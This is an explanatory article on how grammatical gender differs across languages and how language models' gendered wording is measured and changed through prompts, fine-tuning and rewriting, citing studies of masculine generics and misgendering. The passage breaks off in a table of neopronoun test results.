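# Steering language models toward gender-inclusive language with instructions and fine-tuning

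## How languages mark gender and how a model's wording can be changed

Gender-inclusive language is wording meant to avoid excluding people by gender. English speakers use it when they write "firefighter" instead of "fireman", or "they" for a doctor whose gender nobody has mentioned. Guidelines for it appeared in several professions in the 1970s (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, 2016). Large language models now produce many of the texts that such guidelines address, and they often use "he" or masculine nouns by default. People can change this wording mainly by writing instructions into the prompt or by training the model further on chosen text. How well either method works depends a good deal on the language.

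Three invented answers to the request "Write a job advertisement for a nurse" illustrate how languages mark gender. An English advertisement might begin "We are looking for a nurse to join our surgical ward". The noun "nurse" applies to people of any gender, so the writer faces a choice only when a later sentence needs a pronoun. "She will report to the ward manager" implies that the nurse is a woman, while "they" or "you" leaves gender unspecified.

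In German, the writer of a job advertisement has to choose how to handle gender at the first noun. "Wir suchen eine Pflegefachfrau" means "We are looking for a female nurse", while "Wir suchen einen Pflegefachmann" literally specifies a male nurse. The advertisement can name both, or it can use "Pflegefachperson" (nursing professional), a title that nurses may apply for under the *Pflegestudiumstärkungsgesetz* (2023). Holders of older nursing titles can also switch to neutral versions, according to *Merkblatt 3 Pflegeberufegesetz (PflBG)* (2025), a leaflet from HLfGP in the state of Hesse. Section 11 of Germany's *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006) forbids discriminatory job advertisements, and applicants who suffer discrimination can claim compensation. An advertisement must normally be gender-neutral or name both genders, according to *Diskriminierung in Stellenanzeigen* (2024), a leaflet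 from the advice centre Schwulenberatung Berlin.

A Turkish advertisement could begin "Hemşire arıyoruz" ("We are looking for a nurse"). The noun has no separate masculine and feminine forms, and the pronoun "o" means both "he" and "she", so the writer doesn't have to specify the nurse's gender. Readers may still picture a woman. Aca, Kırcal-Şahin and colleagues note in *Gender stereotypes and professional experiences of female nurses in Türkiye* (2025) that men could not legally become nurses in Türkiye until 2007 and that the profession remains mostly female.

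### Three types of language

The three advertisements fall into the three classes that researchers commonly use: grammatical gender languages, natural gender languages and genderless languages.

German, Polish and French are grammatical gender languages, in which every noun has a gender, including nouns for things. In Polish, the word for plum is feminine, the word for tomato is masculine and the word for apple is neuter. For people, the gender of the noun usually follows the gender of the person, so a Polish teacher is "nauczycielka" if she is a woman and "nauczyciel" if he is a man. Other words must agree with the noun. German "eine kluge Studentin" (a clever female student) marks the feminine on the article, the adjective and the noun, so changing only the noun would create a grammatical error.

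These languages also have a masculine generic, a masculine form that speakers use for mixed groups or for people of unknown gender. In Polish, a masculine noun can also refer to a specific woman. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, give the example "niemiecka polityk, Ursula von der Leyen", where the feminine adjective "niemiecka" ("German") modifies the masculine noun "polityk" ("politician").

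English is a natural gender language. It marks gender in its pronouns, but most of its nouns for people, such as "neighbor" and "student", show no gender. A small number of nouns, such as "chairman", are exceptions, and most of these have a ready replacement.

Turkish and Finnish are genderless: neither nouns for people nor pronouns normally show gender. They are not free of it, though. Turkish "adam" means both "man" and "human being", and some Finnish job titles end in "-mies" (man), among them "lakimies" (lawyer). The usual remedies differ by type, as Sczesny and colleagues set out:

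| Type | Where gender shows | "Student" | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical gender (German, French) | Nouns, pronouns and the words that agree with them | German "Student" (male), "Studentin" (female) | Name women explicitly, and use neutral words |
| Natural gender (English, Swedish) | Mainly pronouns | "student", then "he" or "she" | Use neutral words |
| Genderless (Turkish, Finnish) | A few individual words | Turkish "öğrenci", then "o" | Policies generally seem unnecessary |

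The division into three types is a simplification, and Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019) distinguish five in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*. They put Norwegian and Dutch in a separate class because these languages have grammatical gender but use most nouns for people regardless of the person's gender, much as English does. They also separate languages with a few traces of gender, such as Basque, from fully genderless ones. Three types are mostly enough for predicting the difficulties an instruction to a model will encounter.

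### Forms of inclusive wording

A gender-neutral form does not indicate a person's gender. English has "firefighter", and German has "Lehrkraft" (teaching staff member), which is grammatically feminine but can refer to a person of any gender. Neutral wording is possible in German because a noun's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it refers to.

A paired form names both genders, as in "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" (female and male citizens). Pairs are long, and their linking word can depend on the sentence. Pomerenke (2022) notes in *INCLUSIFY* that a German plural pair takes "und" (and) in a positive statement but "oder" (or) in a negative one. Pairs also rely on a feminine noun of equal standing, which some languages lack for certain jobs. In Polish, "sekretarka" means a personal assistant, while the masculine "sekretarz" can also mean a high government official. Sczesny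 and colleagues report that, in Italian, audiences found a woman less persuasive when she was introduced with the feminine title "professoressa" than with the masculine "professore".

Typographic forms shorten the pair into one word with a sign in it, such as the gender star in "Kolleg\*innen" (colleagues). Other German writers prefer a colon, an underscore or a capital I. According to Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, the star, colon and underscore also include people who are neither women nor men, while the capital I covers only women and men. Such forms work best in the plural, where German uses the same article for everyone. In the singular, neighbouring words need signs too. Pomerenke gives the example of a job advertisement for "eine\*n talentierte\*n Professor\*in, der/die Meister\*in seines/ihres Faches ist" (a talented professor who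 is a master of the subject). He calls such sentences hardly legible and recommends the pair instead.

Neopronouns are newly coined pronouns other than "he", "she" and "they", such as "xe" in English. The Swedish neopronoun "hen", used alongside "hon" (she) and "han" (he), has been more successful than the English ones.

Researchers define the terms in this field differently, which matters when someone uses them in an instruction. Wróblewska and Żuk call language inclusive only if it explicitly marks all genders. They contrast it with neutral language, which marks none, and consider fully neutral Polish largely unnatural. Pomerenke counts both strategies as inclusive and lists "gender-neutral language" as a synonym for inclusive language. He also notes that "gendered language" is a criticism in English but a term of approval in German, where it means wording that includes more than one gender.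 Below, "gender-inclusive language" covers neutral, paired and typographic forms as well as neopronouns, and "neutral" refers only to words that show no gender. Narrower uses of "inclusive" are identified where they occur.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a probability. During training, a program runs the function over enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

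If "nurse" and "she" occur together often enough in the training text, "she" becomes a probable continuation, even though nobody gave the model a rule about nurses. Models also pick up general imbalances in the text. Sczesny and colleagues cite an analysis of 800,000 Reuters news messages from 1996 and 1997 in which "he" was more frequent than "she". Wróblewska and Żuk observe an added difficulty for languages like Polish: most training text is English, so a model learns about gender on nouns from a much smaller share of the data, and that share mostly follows the masculine convention.

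Researchers can read these probabilities directly. Bartl and colleagues gave models a pair of sentences such as "The athletes were waiting on the steps. It was obvious that some of the ..." and compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. In Qwen-2.5, a model with 32 billion weights that they tested around the end of 2024, "people" was the most likely continuation after a neutral noun. But the log probability of "men" was 1.107 higher than that of "women", which makes "men" about three times as probable (e^1.107 ≈ 3.03), even though the first sentence gave no reason to prefer either.

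Models do worst with words that are rare in their training text. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compares 20 models on 11 families of pronouns. Most of the large ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, scored above 0.90 out of 1 on recognizing "he" and "she", but even the best rarely passed 0.50 on neopronouns. One would expect this ranking from next-word prediction. The models tested are all from the GPT-4o generation or older, and newer ones may well do better.

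### Where people can intervene

The easiest way to change a model's wording is to change the text it continues. A developer or company can put a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the user's message, and every later prediction then depends on it. An instruction such as "Do not use pronouns that assume a person's gender" should make "they" more probable in the nurse advertisement and "she" less so. The instruction does not change the model's weights, so if someone deletes it, the old tendency returns. An instruction like this, added to prevent unwanted gendered wording, is a guardrail in the sense used below.

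System prompts can go into much more detail. The one Wróblewska and Żuk wrote for Polish gives the model the role of an editor. It defines which expressions exclude people, lists the alternatives that suit each kind of text, and explains how the rest of the sentence must agree. A user without access to the system prompt can put a similar instruction in the message.

A prompt can also include examples. In few-shot prompting, the writer provides a few solved cases, such as two masculine sentences each followed by an inclusive version, and then the sentence to rewrite. The most likely continuation of this pattern is an inclusive version of that last sentence. This helps when the desired form is easier to show than to describe, which is often true of German endings. A prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot", and researchers usually use it as the baseline.

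Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of texts until it becomes more likely to use the desired wording, even when no instruction mentions it. Two of the researchers behind the Qwen-2.5 measurement had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small model, on gender-neutral text. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of a request and its ideal answer. In the Polish dataset, each proofreading example pairs a request and a passage in standard Polish with a version of the passage that linguists rewrote by hand.

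Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction, stored as two narrow matrices that are multiplied together. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has only about 131,000.

Some researchers change a model's internal parts without retraining all of it. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) concerns changes to individual neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect.

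The remaining option is to rewrite the model's output without changing the model. This works on any text, including text written by people, and the tools predate chatbots. A word list can handle much of English, because a program can replace "chairman" with "chairperson" without changing anything else. German tools also have to correct the articles and adjectives. Pomerenke's program first flags masculine generics and then suggests replacements. On his 2022 benchmark, it found 89% of the words it should have flagged, and 82% of its flags were correct. Suggesting replacements was harder, and one of the top five suggestions matched the wording chosen in real texts in 44% of cases.

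A language model can also do the rewriting and handle much of the grammar, but it cannot supply facts that the text leaves out. "Die Lehrer" may mean the teachers of a school, whatever their gender, or a group of male teachers. If the surrounding text does not show which is meant, a rewrite to "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" may add women to a group that had none.

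## The masculine generic, its effect on readers and its frequency in model output

"Die Lehrer" is ambiguous because a masculine generic looks the same as a masculine specific, which refers to a particular man or a group of men. French and Spanish have the same ambiguity.

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) uses two French sentences to distinguish the masculine generic from the masculine that refers to a man. In "Les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier" (the students took part in the workshop), "les étudiants" is a masculine generic because it can refer to a mixed group. In "Cet étudiant a participé à l'atelier" (this student took part in the workshop), the masculine "cet" points to one student, who is a man.

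The plural offers no such clue, because "les étudiants" is correct both for twelve men and for eleven women and one man. A reader has to work out which is meant from the rest of the text or from knowledge of the group. A singular noun can also be a masculine generic, as in "Un athlète doit s'entraîner régulièrement" (an athlete must train regularly), where the athlete's gender is irrelevant.

Whether a masculine noun is generic can depend on information that comes later in the text. In *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) trained their annotators on a German news item about the arrest of two suspected terrorists. "Terroristen" could be generic until a later sentence mentions that the two are brothers. The annotators then classified 6,195 occurrences of 21 German nouns in press texts from 2006 to 2020. "Mitarbeiter" (employee) and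 "Präsident" (president) were each masculine in 87% of their occurrences, but 90% of the masculine uses of "Mitarbeiter" were generic, against 3% for "Präsident". The extremes were "Bürger" (citizen) at 99% and "Leiter" (head of a department or organisation) at 1%. A program that counts masculine nouns in a model's output would therefore badly overstate the number of masculine generics in some texts.

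### Whether readers take it as neutral

If the masculine generic were neutral, readers would accept women as members of the group as easily as men. *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) tested this in English, French and German. Participants read a sentence that introduced a group by its role, such as "The spies came out ...", and then decided whether a second sentence, which mentioned, for example, "one of the women", was a sensible continuation.

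The English speakers followed stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. The French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, took longer to accept a continuation about women, even when the group was stereotypically female, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. A likely reason is that the masculine form is ambiguous. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009) explain that in French it can mark an arbitrary grammatical class, refer specifically to males, or include everyone, and that children have to learn all three uses.

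Critics object that the 2008 experiment used only definite plurals, such as "Die Spione kamen aus dem Besprechungsraum" (the spies came out of the meeting room). The linguist Zifonun considers these untypical and regards indefinite phrases about nobody in particular, such as "the situation of foreigners in Germany", as the normal case. The press data partly support this, since Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found that masculine generics are associated with indefinite phrases, though much less strongly than with plurals. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Körner and colleagues, which used quantifiers such as "alle" (all) and still found a male bias.

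Bröder and Rosar (2025), in *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, addressed the objection more directly. They tested only statements about a whole class of people, a narrower sense of "generic" than usual. In the summer of 2022 they gave 53 German speakers sentences such as "A jogger should always wear comfortable shoes", followed by a sentence with gaps for two first names, one for a person whose shoes were too small and one for a person whose shoes were comfortable. With two gaps, nobody had to choose between a man and a woman. The researchers presented the task as a survey on naming trends, and some of the sentences asked for names for animals. They excluded seven further people who guessed the real purpose.

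For the twelve main nouns, 61.7% of the names were male. The share depended heavily on the stereotype attached to the noun:

| Stereotype | Examples | Male names |
|---|---|---|
| Male | "Fußballspieler" (footballer), "Programmierer" (programmer) | 82.4% |
| Neutral | "Jogger", "Schriftsteller" (writer) | 59.2% |
| Female | "Friseur" (hairdresser), "Katzenbesitzer" (cat owner) | 43.4% |

Women do come to mind after a masculine noun under some conditions. Participants wrote no female names for "Fußballspieler" (football player), but 60.4% of the names they wrote for "Katzenbesitzer" (cat owner) were female. Nouns for hobbies and other roles drew more female names than nouns for occupations. Women also wrote more female names than men did. The 2008 experiment has also been criticized because its German participants were all women, but if women think of women more readily, such a sample should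 have made the male bias harder to find. Singular and plural nouns hardly differed overall, but the first name was male in 72.5% of cases after a singular and 65.7% after a plural.

The experiment is weak evidence of how much of this bias is due to grammar, because every participant read masculine nouns and no group read paired or neutral forms for comparison. Some of the bias seems to come from a general habit of thinking of men first. After "Personen" (persons), which is grammatically feminine, 18 of 26 people still wrote a male name in the first gap, although the sentence was about people under contract to a management agency, which may have suggested men.

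Hilmar Brohmer and colleagues did vary the wording when they asked people to name three public figures, according to Universität Graz's *Wie weiblich sind Politiker*. After typographic forms such as "Künstler\*innen" (artists), people named up to 1.4 women on average, more than after the masculine. Neutral phrases such as "people from sport" fell in between. People named the most women after the spelling with a capital I, but even then they named about as many men. Doyen and Todirascu describe a similar French survey from 2017, in which people named women more often after paired or neutral wording.

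Telling readers that a masculine noun is meant for everyone does not seem to be enough either. In two German experiments described by the science news service idw, readers learned that a circumflex after a noun, as in "Nachrichtensprecher^" (newsreaders), signalled the generic meaning. They still associated the noun with men more than with women. The imbalance disappeared when the sentence itself contained a hint that both were meant, such as a mention of suits and dresses. These results suggest that the footnote common in German documents, which states that all masculine forms refer to everyone, may not prevent the male association.

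In German and French, the masculine generic is generally not neutral, though it can come close for some nouns and in some contexts.

### The Real Academia Española's argument that the masculine is inclusive

The Real Academia Española (2020), Spain's language academy, sees no need to replace the masculine generic. Its report on the wording of the Spanish constitution, requested by the deputy prime minister, distinguishes two meanings of "lenguaje inclusivo". In the first, "los españoles" (the Spaniards) is not inclusive, and a writer has to use "los españoles y las españolas", a collective such as "la población española" or a phrase such as "toda persona española". In the second, masculine forms are also inclusive if the context makes clear that they refer to men and women. The constitution mostly follows the second, for example in giving "todos los españoles" the right to decent housing.

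The Academia bases its argument on the unmarked term, the member of a pair that speakers use by default. In its view, "los pasajeros del avión" (the passengers on the plane) neither makes female passengers invisible nor disrespects them, because Spanish speakers everywhere understand it to include them. Agreement follows the same default, so a man and a woman are "amigos" (friends) who live "juntos" (together), both masculine forms. The default also applies to things. In Article 7 of the constitution, the masculine adjective "democráticos" describes both a feminine noun for structure and a masculine one for functioning. Since structures have no sex, the Academia concludes that the choice of the masculine can be purely grammatical.

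It adds that no institution decided on these rules, and that we can learn little about a society from them. French and Italian differ in which masculine forms can include women, but this has no effect on equality between men and women in Switzerland, where people speak both.

The Academia admits exceptions. "Los enfermeros" (the nurses) rarely includes female nurses, because women have traditionally dominated the profession. A writer who means to include them has to mention them. In "¿Cuántos hermanos tienes?", "hermanos" can refer to siblings or only to brothers. The constitution also has a few doubtful cases. Article 30 referred to the military obligations of "los españoles", but only men had to serve in 1978, so the drafters probably meant men. The Academia recommends naming both fathers and mothers in a passage on the duties of "los padres" (parents or fathers), because the previous paragraph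 mentions mothers separately.

As an account of Spanish grammar this is persuasive, and someone who reads "todos los españoles" in the constitution as excluding women has misread it. But the experiments measure how readily readers think of women, and readers can be slower to do so even when a phrase includes women. The Academia's claim about invisibility is also about readers, yet it rests on the linguistic intuition of speakers. The German and French results give some reason to doubt such intuitions, although the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments tested Spanish. The example of nurses is also odd beside the German data. In Spanish the predominance of women makes the masculine less inclusive, whereas in German the stereotypically female nouns brought the most women to mind. Results from one language may not carry over to another even when the grammar looks alike.

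The two definitions also make the instruction "use inclusive language" ambiguous in a prompt. A Spanish model that answers with "los ciudadanos" (the citizens) has followed it under the second definition but not under the first.

### What inclusive wording costs readers

People often complain that gender-inclusive German makes texts long and hard to read. In *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024) measured how many words a writer would need to change. Two annotators marked these words in 261 press texts from the news agency dpa and three magazines, dating from 2006 to 2020.

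On average, 0.95% of the words would need changing, or about 10% of the words that refer to people. More than a third of the texts would need no changes. Of the 887 affected words, 799 were nouns. Articles and adjectives seldom had to change.

The figure counts the words to be replaced but not any words the replacements add. "Sozialdemokratinnen und Sozialdemokraten" (female and male Social Democrats), for example, is three words instead of one. Replacing all 799 nouns with pairs would add about 1,600 words to the collection of 93,533, which is still a modest increase of 1.7%, and a gender star would add none. But news reports need relatively few changes because they often concern named individuals, and the magazines already needed more than the agency reports (1.18% against 0.73%). Job advertisements and regulations would probably need many more, because they are largely about unnamed people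 and often use the singular.

A small number of awkward words could still slow a reader down a lot, so the percentage alone doesn't show how inclusive language affects reading. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues review experiments that tested this effect. Three German studies, by Braun and colleagues (2007), Blake and Klimmt (2010) and Friedrich and Heise (2019), found that inclusive language did not make texts harder to understand. In French, Gygax and Gesto (2007) found that people read more slowly when they first met an inclusive form but soon returned to their usual speed. Speyer and Schleef (2019) found much the same for English singular "they", among both learners and native speakers.

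### How often models write masculine generics in French

Doyen and Todirascu measured how often language models use masculine generics when answering everyday requests that don't mention gender. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. These were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

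Only nouns for people can be masculine generics, so the researchers first needed a list of them. The existing French database had 1,107 entries, and they added nouns from dictionaries, Wiktionary, Wikidata and a database of masculine and feminine pairs. For the two least reliable collections, they trained three classifiers to recognise nouns for humans and kept a word only if all three agreed. The final database has 16,652 nouns, 5,140 of them exclusively masculine.

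The prompts came from four datasets of requests and answers, about 232,000 pairs in all:

- oracle, questions and answers by users of French Wikipedia
- oasst2, the French part of a collection of conversations written by volunteers
- hh_rlhf, a French translation of a dataset from Anthropic
- alpaca, which GPT-3.5 generated

The researchers removed prompts that seemed to concern a particular person, such as those with a name, the question word "qui" (who), or a possessive before a human noun, as in "my teacher". They divided the rest by whether they contained a masculine generic. The first experiment used 10,000 prompts without one, such as "How do some medications cause weight gain?". The second used 4,556 prompts with one, such as "Quelles sont les conditions pour devenir sauveteur ?" (What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?).

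A program then searched the answers for masculine generics and inclusive or neutral forms. Many French nouns for people also have another meaning ("facteur" means both "postman" and "factor"), so GPT-4o mini checked whether each noun referred to a human in context. On a sample of 2,013 nouns, it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

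On average, 78.55% of the answers to prompts with a masculine generic contained at least one masculine generic themselves, compared with 27.57% of the answers to prompts without one. The second figure is low mainly because an answer about medication or quantum computers may not mention people at all. Among the answers that contained a human noun, 69% to 76% had a masculine generic in the first experiment, depending on the model, and 92% to 96% in the second.

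French speakers write in much the same way. In the human answers from oasst2 and oracle, the rates were 22.9% and 30.9% overall, and 74% and 73% among answers that mentioned people. The models appear to have learned ordinary written French, including its masculine generics.

The models seldom used alternatives to the masculine generic. Doyen and Todirascu reserve "inclusive" for neopronouns like "iel" and forms that name or mark more than one gender, such as "il ou elle" (he or she) and "utilisateur·ices" (users). Such forms appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers in the first experiment, and no model used a neopronoun except to explain what it was. Neutral nouns, mostly "personne" (person), appeared in roughly one answer in ten. Llama used inclusive forms most often, though not always correctly. It began a letter to a teacher with "Monsieur(e)", although the feminine of "Monsieur" is "Madame",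 and offered "Mari(e)" for husband or wife, although the French for wife is "femme".

The counts contain some noise. The most frequent masculine generics listed for the second experiment include "homme" (man), with 3,589 occurrences, and "monsieur", with 1,667. "Homme" can mean humankind, but "monsieur" is hardly ever generic, so the true rate in that experiment is probably somewhat lower than 78.55%.

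### Comparing models on three ratios

A model can avoid masculine generics by naming both genders or by naming neither, and a single score would hide which it does. Doyen and Todirascu therefore calculate three ratios over all of a model's answers:

- M = masculine generics ÷ all human nouns
- I = inclusive forms ÷ all human nouns
- N = neutral nouns ÷ all human nouns

A low M and a high I and N are desirable. The ratios need not add up to 100%, because some human nouns, such as feminine ones, are not counted in any of them.

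The researchers compare models using Pareto dominance, a concept from economics, so that they do not have to decide how much each ratio matters. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on all three ratios and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal.

Suppose two models each write 20 human nouns. Model A produces 10 masculine generics, 2 inclusive forms and 4 neutral nouns, so M is 50%, I is 10% and N is 20%. Model B produces 12, 1 and 4, which gives 60%, 5% and 20%. A is better on M and I and equal on N, so A dominates B. If B had produced 6 neutral nouns instead of 4, its N would be 30%, higher than A's, and neither model would dominate the other. Both would be Pareto optimal, and choosing between them would require deciding whether neutral nouns are worth more than inclusive forms.

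The table below gives the measured ratios in percent. In each cell, the first number comes from prompts without a masculine generic and the second from prompts with one.

| Model | M | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55.63 / 80.37 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 15.69 / 5.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.97 / 77.17 | 0.11 / 0.22 | 14.86 / 8.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.94 / 78.89 | 0.36 / 0.39 | 16.22 / 6.95 |
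| Llama 3 8B | 54.47 / 78.17 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 15.21 / 6.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.69 / 79.92 | 0.09 / 0.14 | 16.74 / 6.94 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 54.17 / 78.74 | 0.28 / 0.12 | 17.99 / 6.86 |

In the first experiment, Llama dominates Gemini because it is better on all three ratios. Neither Llama nor Mistral Small dominates the other, because Llama has a higher ratio of inclusive forms but Mistral Small is better on the other two ratios.

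Pareto optimality is a lenient standard, however. GPT-4o mini has the highest share of masculine generics of the six models in the first experiment, but it is still Pareto optimal because it has a higher share of inclusive forms than Mistral Small (0.36% against 0.28%). In 10,000 resamples of the data, it kept that status only 55% of the time. The human answers in oasst2 are also Pareto optimal because of their neutral nouns, even though their M of 64.77% is worse than any model's. The differences between the models are small, and this ranking would be of little use to a buyer choosing one for French texts.

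### What the gap between the two rates shows about copying

The two experiments used different questions, not two versions of the same prompts, so the rise from 27.57% to 78.55% may partly reflect what was asked. A question about becoming a lifeguard will almost inevitably lead to an answer that mentions people, while a question about weight gain may not. It is also plausible that the model copies the user's masculine generics, since it works by predicting the next word.

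The published rates give an estimate of how much this matters. Every answer with a masculine generic contains a human noun by definition, so dividing the overall rate of masculine generics by the rate among answers with human nouns gives the share of answers that mention people. Averaged over the six models, that share is 27.57 ÷ 73.1, or about 38%, in the first experiment and 78.55 ÷ 94.7, or about 83%, in the second. If the models had mentioned people in 83% of their answers but otherwise written as they did in the first experiment, the overall rate would have been 0.83 × 73.1, or about 61%. So at least 33 percentage points of the 51-point increase could come from answers mentioning people more often.

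The remaining 18 points are better evidence of copying, as is the rise in M from 54–59% to 77–80%. But the subject matter affects this evidence too, because an answer about lifeguards will probably repeat "sauveteur" several times, and each repetition raises M even if the model refers to everyone else as before. The filtering also differed: the researchers discarded between 28% and 66% of each model's answers in the first experiment because the answers seemed to refer to specific men, but at most about 2% in the second.

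When the prompt contained no masculine generics, around three quarters of the answers that mentioned people still did, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Users who avoid masculine generics will therefore often still get them unless the model is instructed not to use them. Schmidt and Hess (2026) tested such an instruction in German, and it substantially increased neutral and mixed forms.

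A cleaner test of copying would ask a model the same question in several versions, for example with "sauveteur", with "sauveteur ou sauveteuse" and with a phrase about working in water rescue. It would count only the nouns for people that were not in the question. If those nouns were masculine more often after the first version than after the others, the user's wording would be the likely cause.

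## Gender assumptions and gender mistakes, and how they are counted

Masculine generics concern people in general. A model can also use the wrong gendered wording for a particular person, and the kind of error depends on what could be inferred about that person's gender from the text.

Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, distinguish two errors in meeting summaries. A gender assumption is assigning a gender to a participant when the transcript contains no information about it. A gender mistake is assigning the wrong gender when the correct one is stated in the transcript. They score each error as present or absent in a whole summary, so a summary with five unsupported uses of "he" gets the same score as a summary with one.

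### Four hard cases

Suppose a model summarises the transcript of a hospital meeting. The transcript doesn't indicate a doctor's gender, but the summary refers to the doctor as "he". This is a gender assumption, even if the doctor is a man, because the transcript contains no evidence for it. The summary also refers to the chair as "he", which is a gender mistake because her colleagues call her "she" in the transcript.

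Another participant, Anna, has told everyone that her pronoun is "she", but the summary calls her "they". This case is harder, because "they" does not give Anna a wrong gender. Sitaram and colleagues nevertheless describe neutral wording as misgendering when the system has access to the person's pronouns. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) allow neutral pronouns in the scoring rules of *ProText*, but add that "they" can be misgendering for someone who has explicitly asked for "she" or "he", and that it is a known slight against transgender people. A transgender woman may well read "they" as a refusal to call her a woman. "Over-neutralisation" below means neutral wording for a person whose gendered pronouns are stated in the context.

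The transcript identifies the last participant only as Michael, and the summary uses "he". Counting this as an assumption seems reasonable, because the name makes a gender likely without stating it, and the people for whom the guess is wrong are often those whom misgendering hurts most. Sitaram and colleagues list guesses from traditionally gendered names as a source of misgendering. But the case is weaker than the doctor's, since most people called Michael are men and the guess will usually be right. A researcher who accepts names as evidence of gender will report a lower error rate for the same summaries.

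The table compares three ways of handling these cases. The outcomes without a rule are invented.

| Person | Information in the transcript | No rule | Always "they" | Known pronouns, otherwise "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | None | "he" (assumption) | "they" (correct) | "they" (correct) |
| Chair | Colleagues use "she" | "he" (mistake) | "they" (over-neutralisation) | "she" (correct) |
| Anna | She has stated "she" | "she" (correct) | "they" (over-neutralisation) | "she" (correct) |
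| Michael | Name only | "he" (assumption) | "they" (correct) | "they" (correct) |

A rule to always write "they" removes both assumptions, but it makes the wording worse for Anna, whom the model described correctly without it. An evaluation that counted only assumptions would give the rule a perfect score.

### Errors when models rewrite a text

Kotek and colleagues tested how models handle such cases using 640 short English messages that 100 native speakers wrote to specification. In late April 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each message as journalism or make it funnier, then compared the pronouns before and after.

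When the original contained "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gendered one, usually in line with stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they chose masculine pronouns more often than feminine ones. The models also made assumptions about the writer's gender. After a message from someone about to marry a woman, Gemini added a joke about making "an honest man" of the writer, although the message did not mention the writer's gender.

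Some of the counted errors are debatable. Kotek and colleagues count it as an error that GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a Mrs. Thompson, because the original had "they", but many readers would think "Mrs." states her gender. Error rates were highest for titles like this and for family terms such as "husband", so the results depend partly on whether these words are taken to state gender.

The models also sometimes over-neutralised, changing "he" to "they" for a florist and a hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues found this only where "he" went against the job's gender stereotype or the job had none, so a male hairdresser was more likely than a female one to have his pronoun replaced. Gemini also sometimes read singular "they" as plural and changed a neighbour, Mr. Jackson, into "the Jacksons".

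### Stereotyping with the right pronoun

A text can be stereotyped without containing either error. If a reference letter praises a female surgeon mainly for her kindness, when a man with the same record would be praised for his skill, "she" is correct but the description is biased. Changing "she" to "they" would not remove the bias. Wording can also be biased without any pronoun. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports a model's sentence about a person named Lashaun who "didn't want to go to jail".

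A wrong pronoun can have a cause other than a stereotype. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts in which each of three possible causes leads to a different pronoun. One text introduces a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then leaves a gap for the technician's pronoun. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" follows the stereotype of technicians.

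The researchers tested whether repetition, stereotypes and the correct link between a person and a pronoun each influence which pronoun a model chooses. In ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, they copied parts of a model's internal activity from one text into its processing of another, and checked whether the pronoun changed as each influence would predict. All three influences were present, and a combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. Repetition was clearly separate from the other two, which overlapped. An instruction against stereotypes may therefore do little to prevent errors that come from confusing two people.

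### The 2025 evaluation of nonbinary pronouns

A model has to learn a person's unusual pronouns from the text and then use them correctly. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five models available in July 2025. Each English prompt listed a person's pronouns, for example "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and the model had to supply the right form in a later sentence. The test covered "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. In the table, the first figure is the percentage correct without examples, and the second is the percentage with a few solved examples in the prompt.

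| Model | "he" | "they" | Lowest neopronoun | Highest neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 / 93.3 | 98.2 / 99.4 | 95.3 / 93.9 | 98.9 / 99.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 / 86.4 | 99.1 / 96.3 | 92.9 / 98.9 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 / 77.9 | 24.0 / 99.7 | 1.2 / 72.6 | 70.0 / 97.3 |
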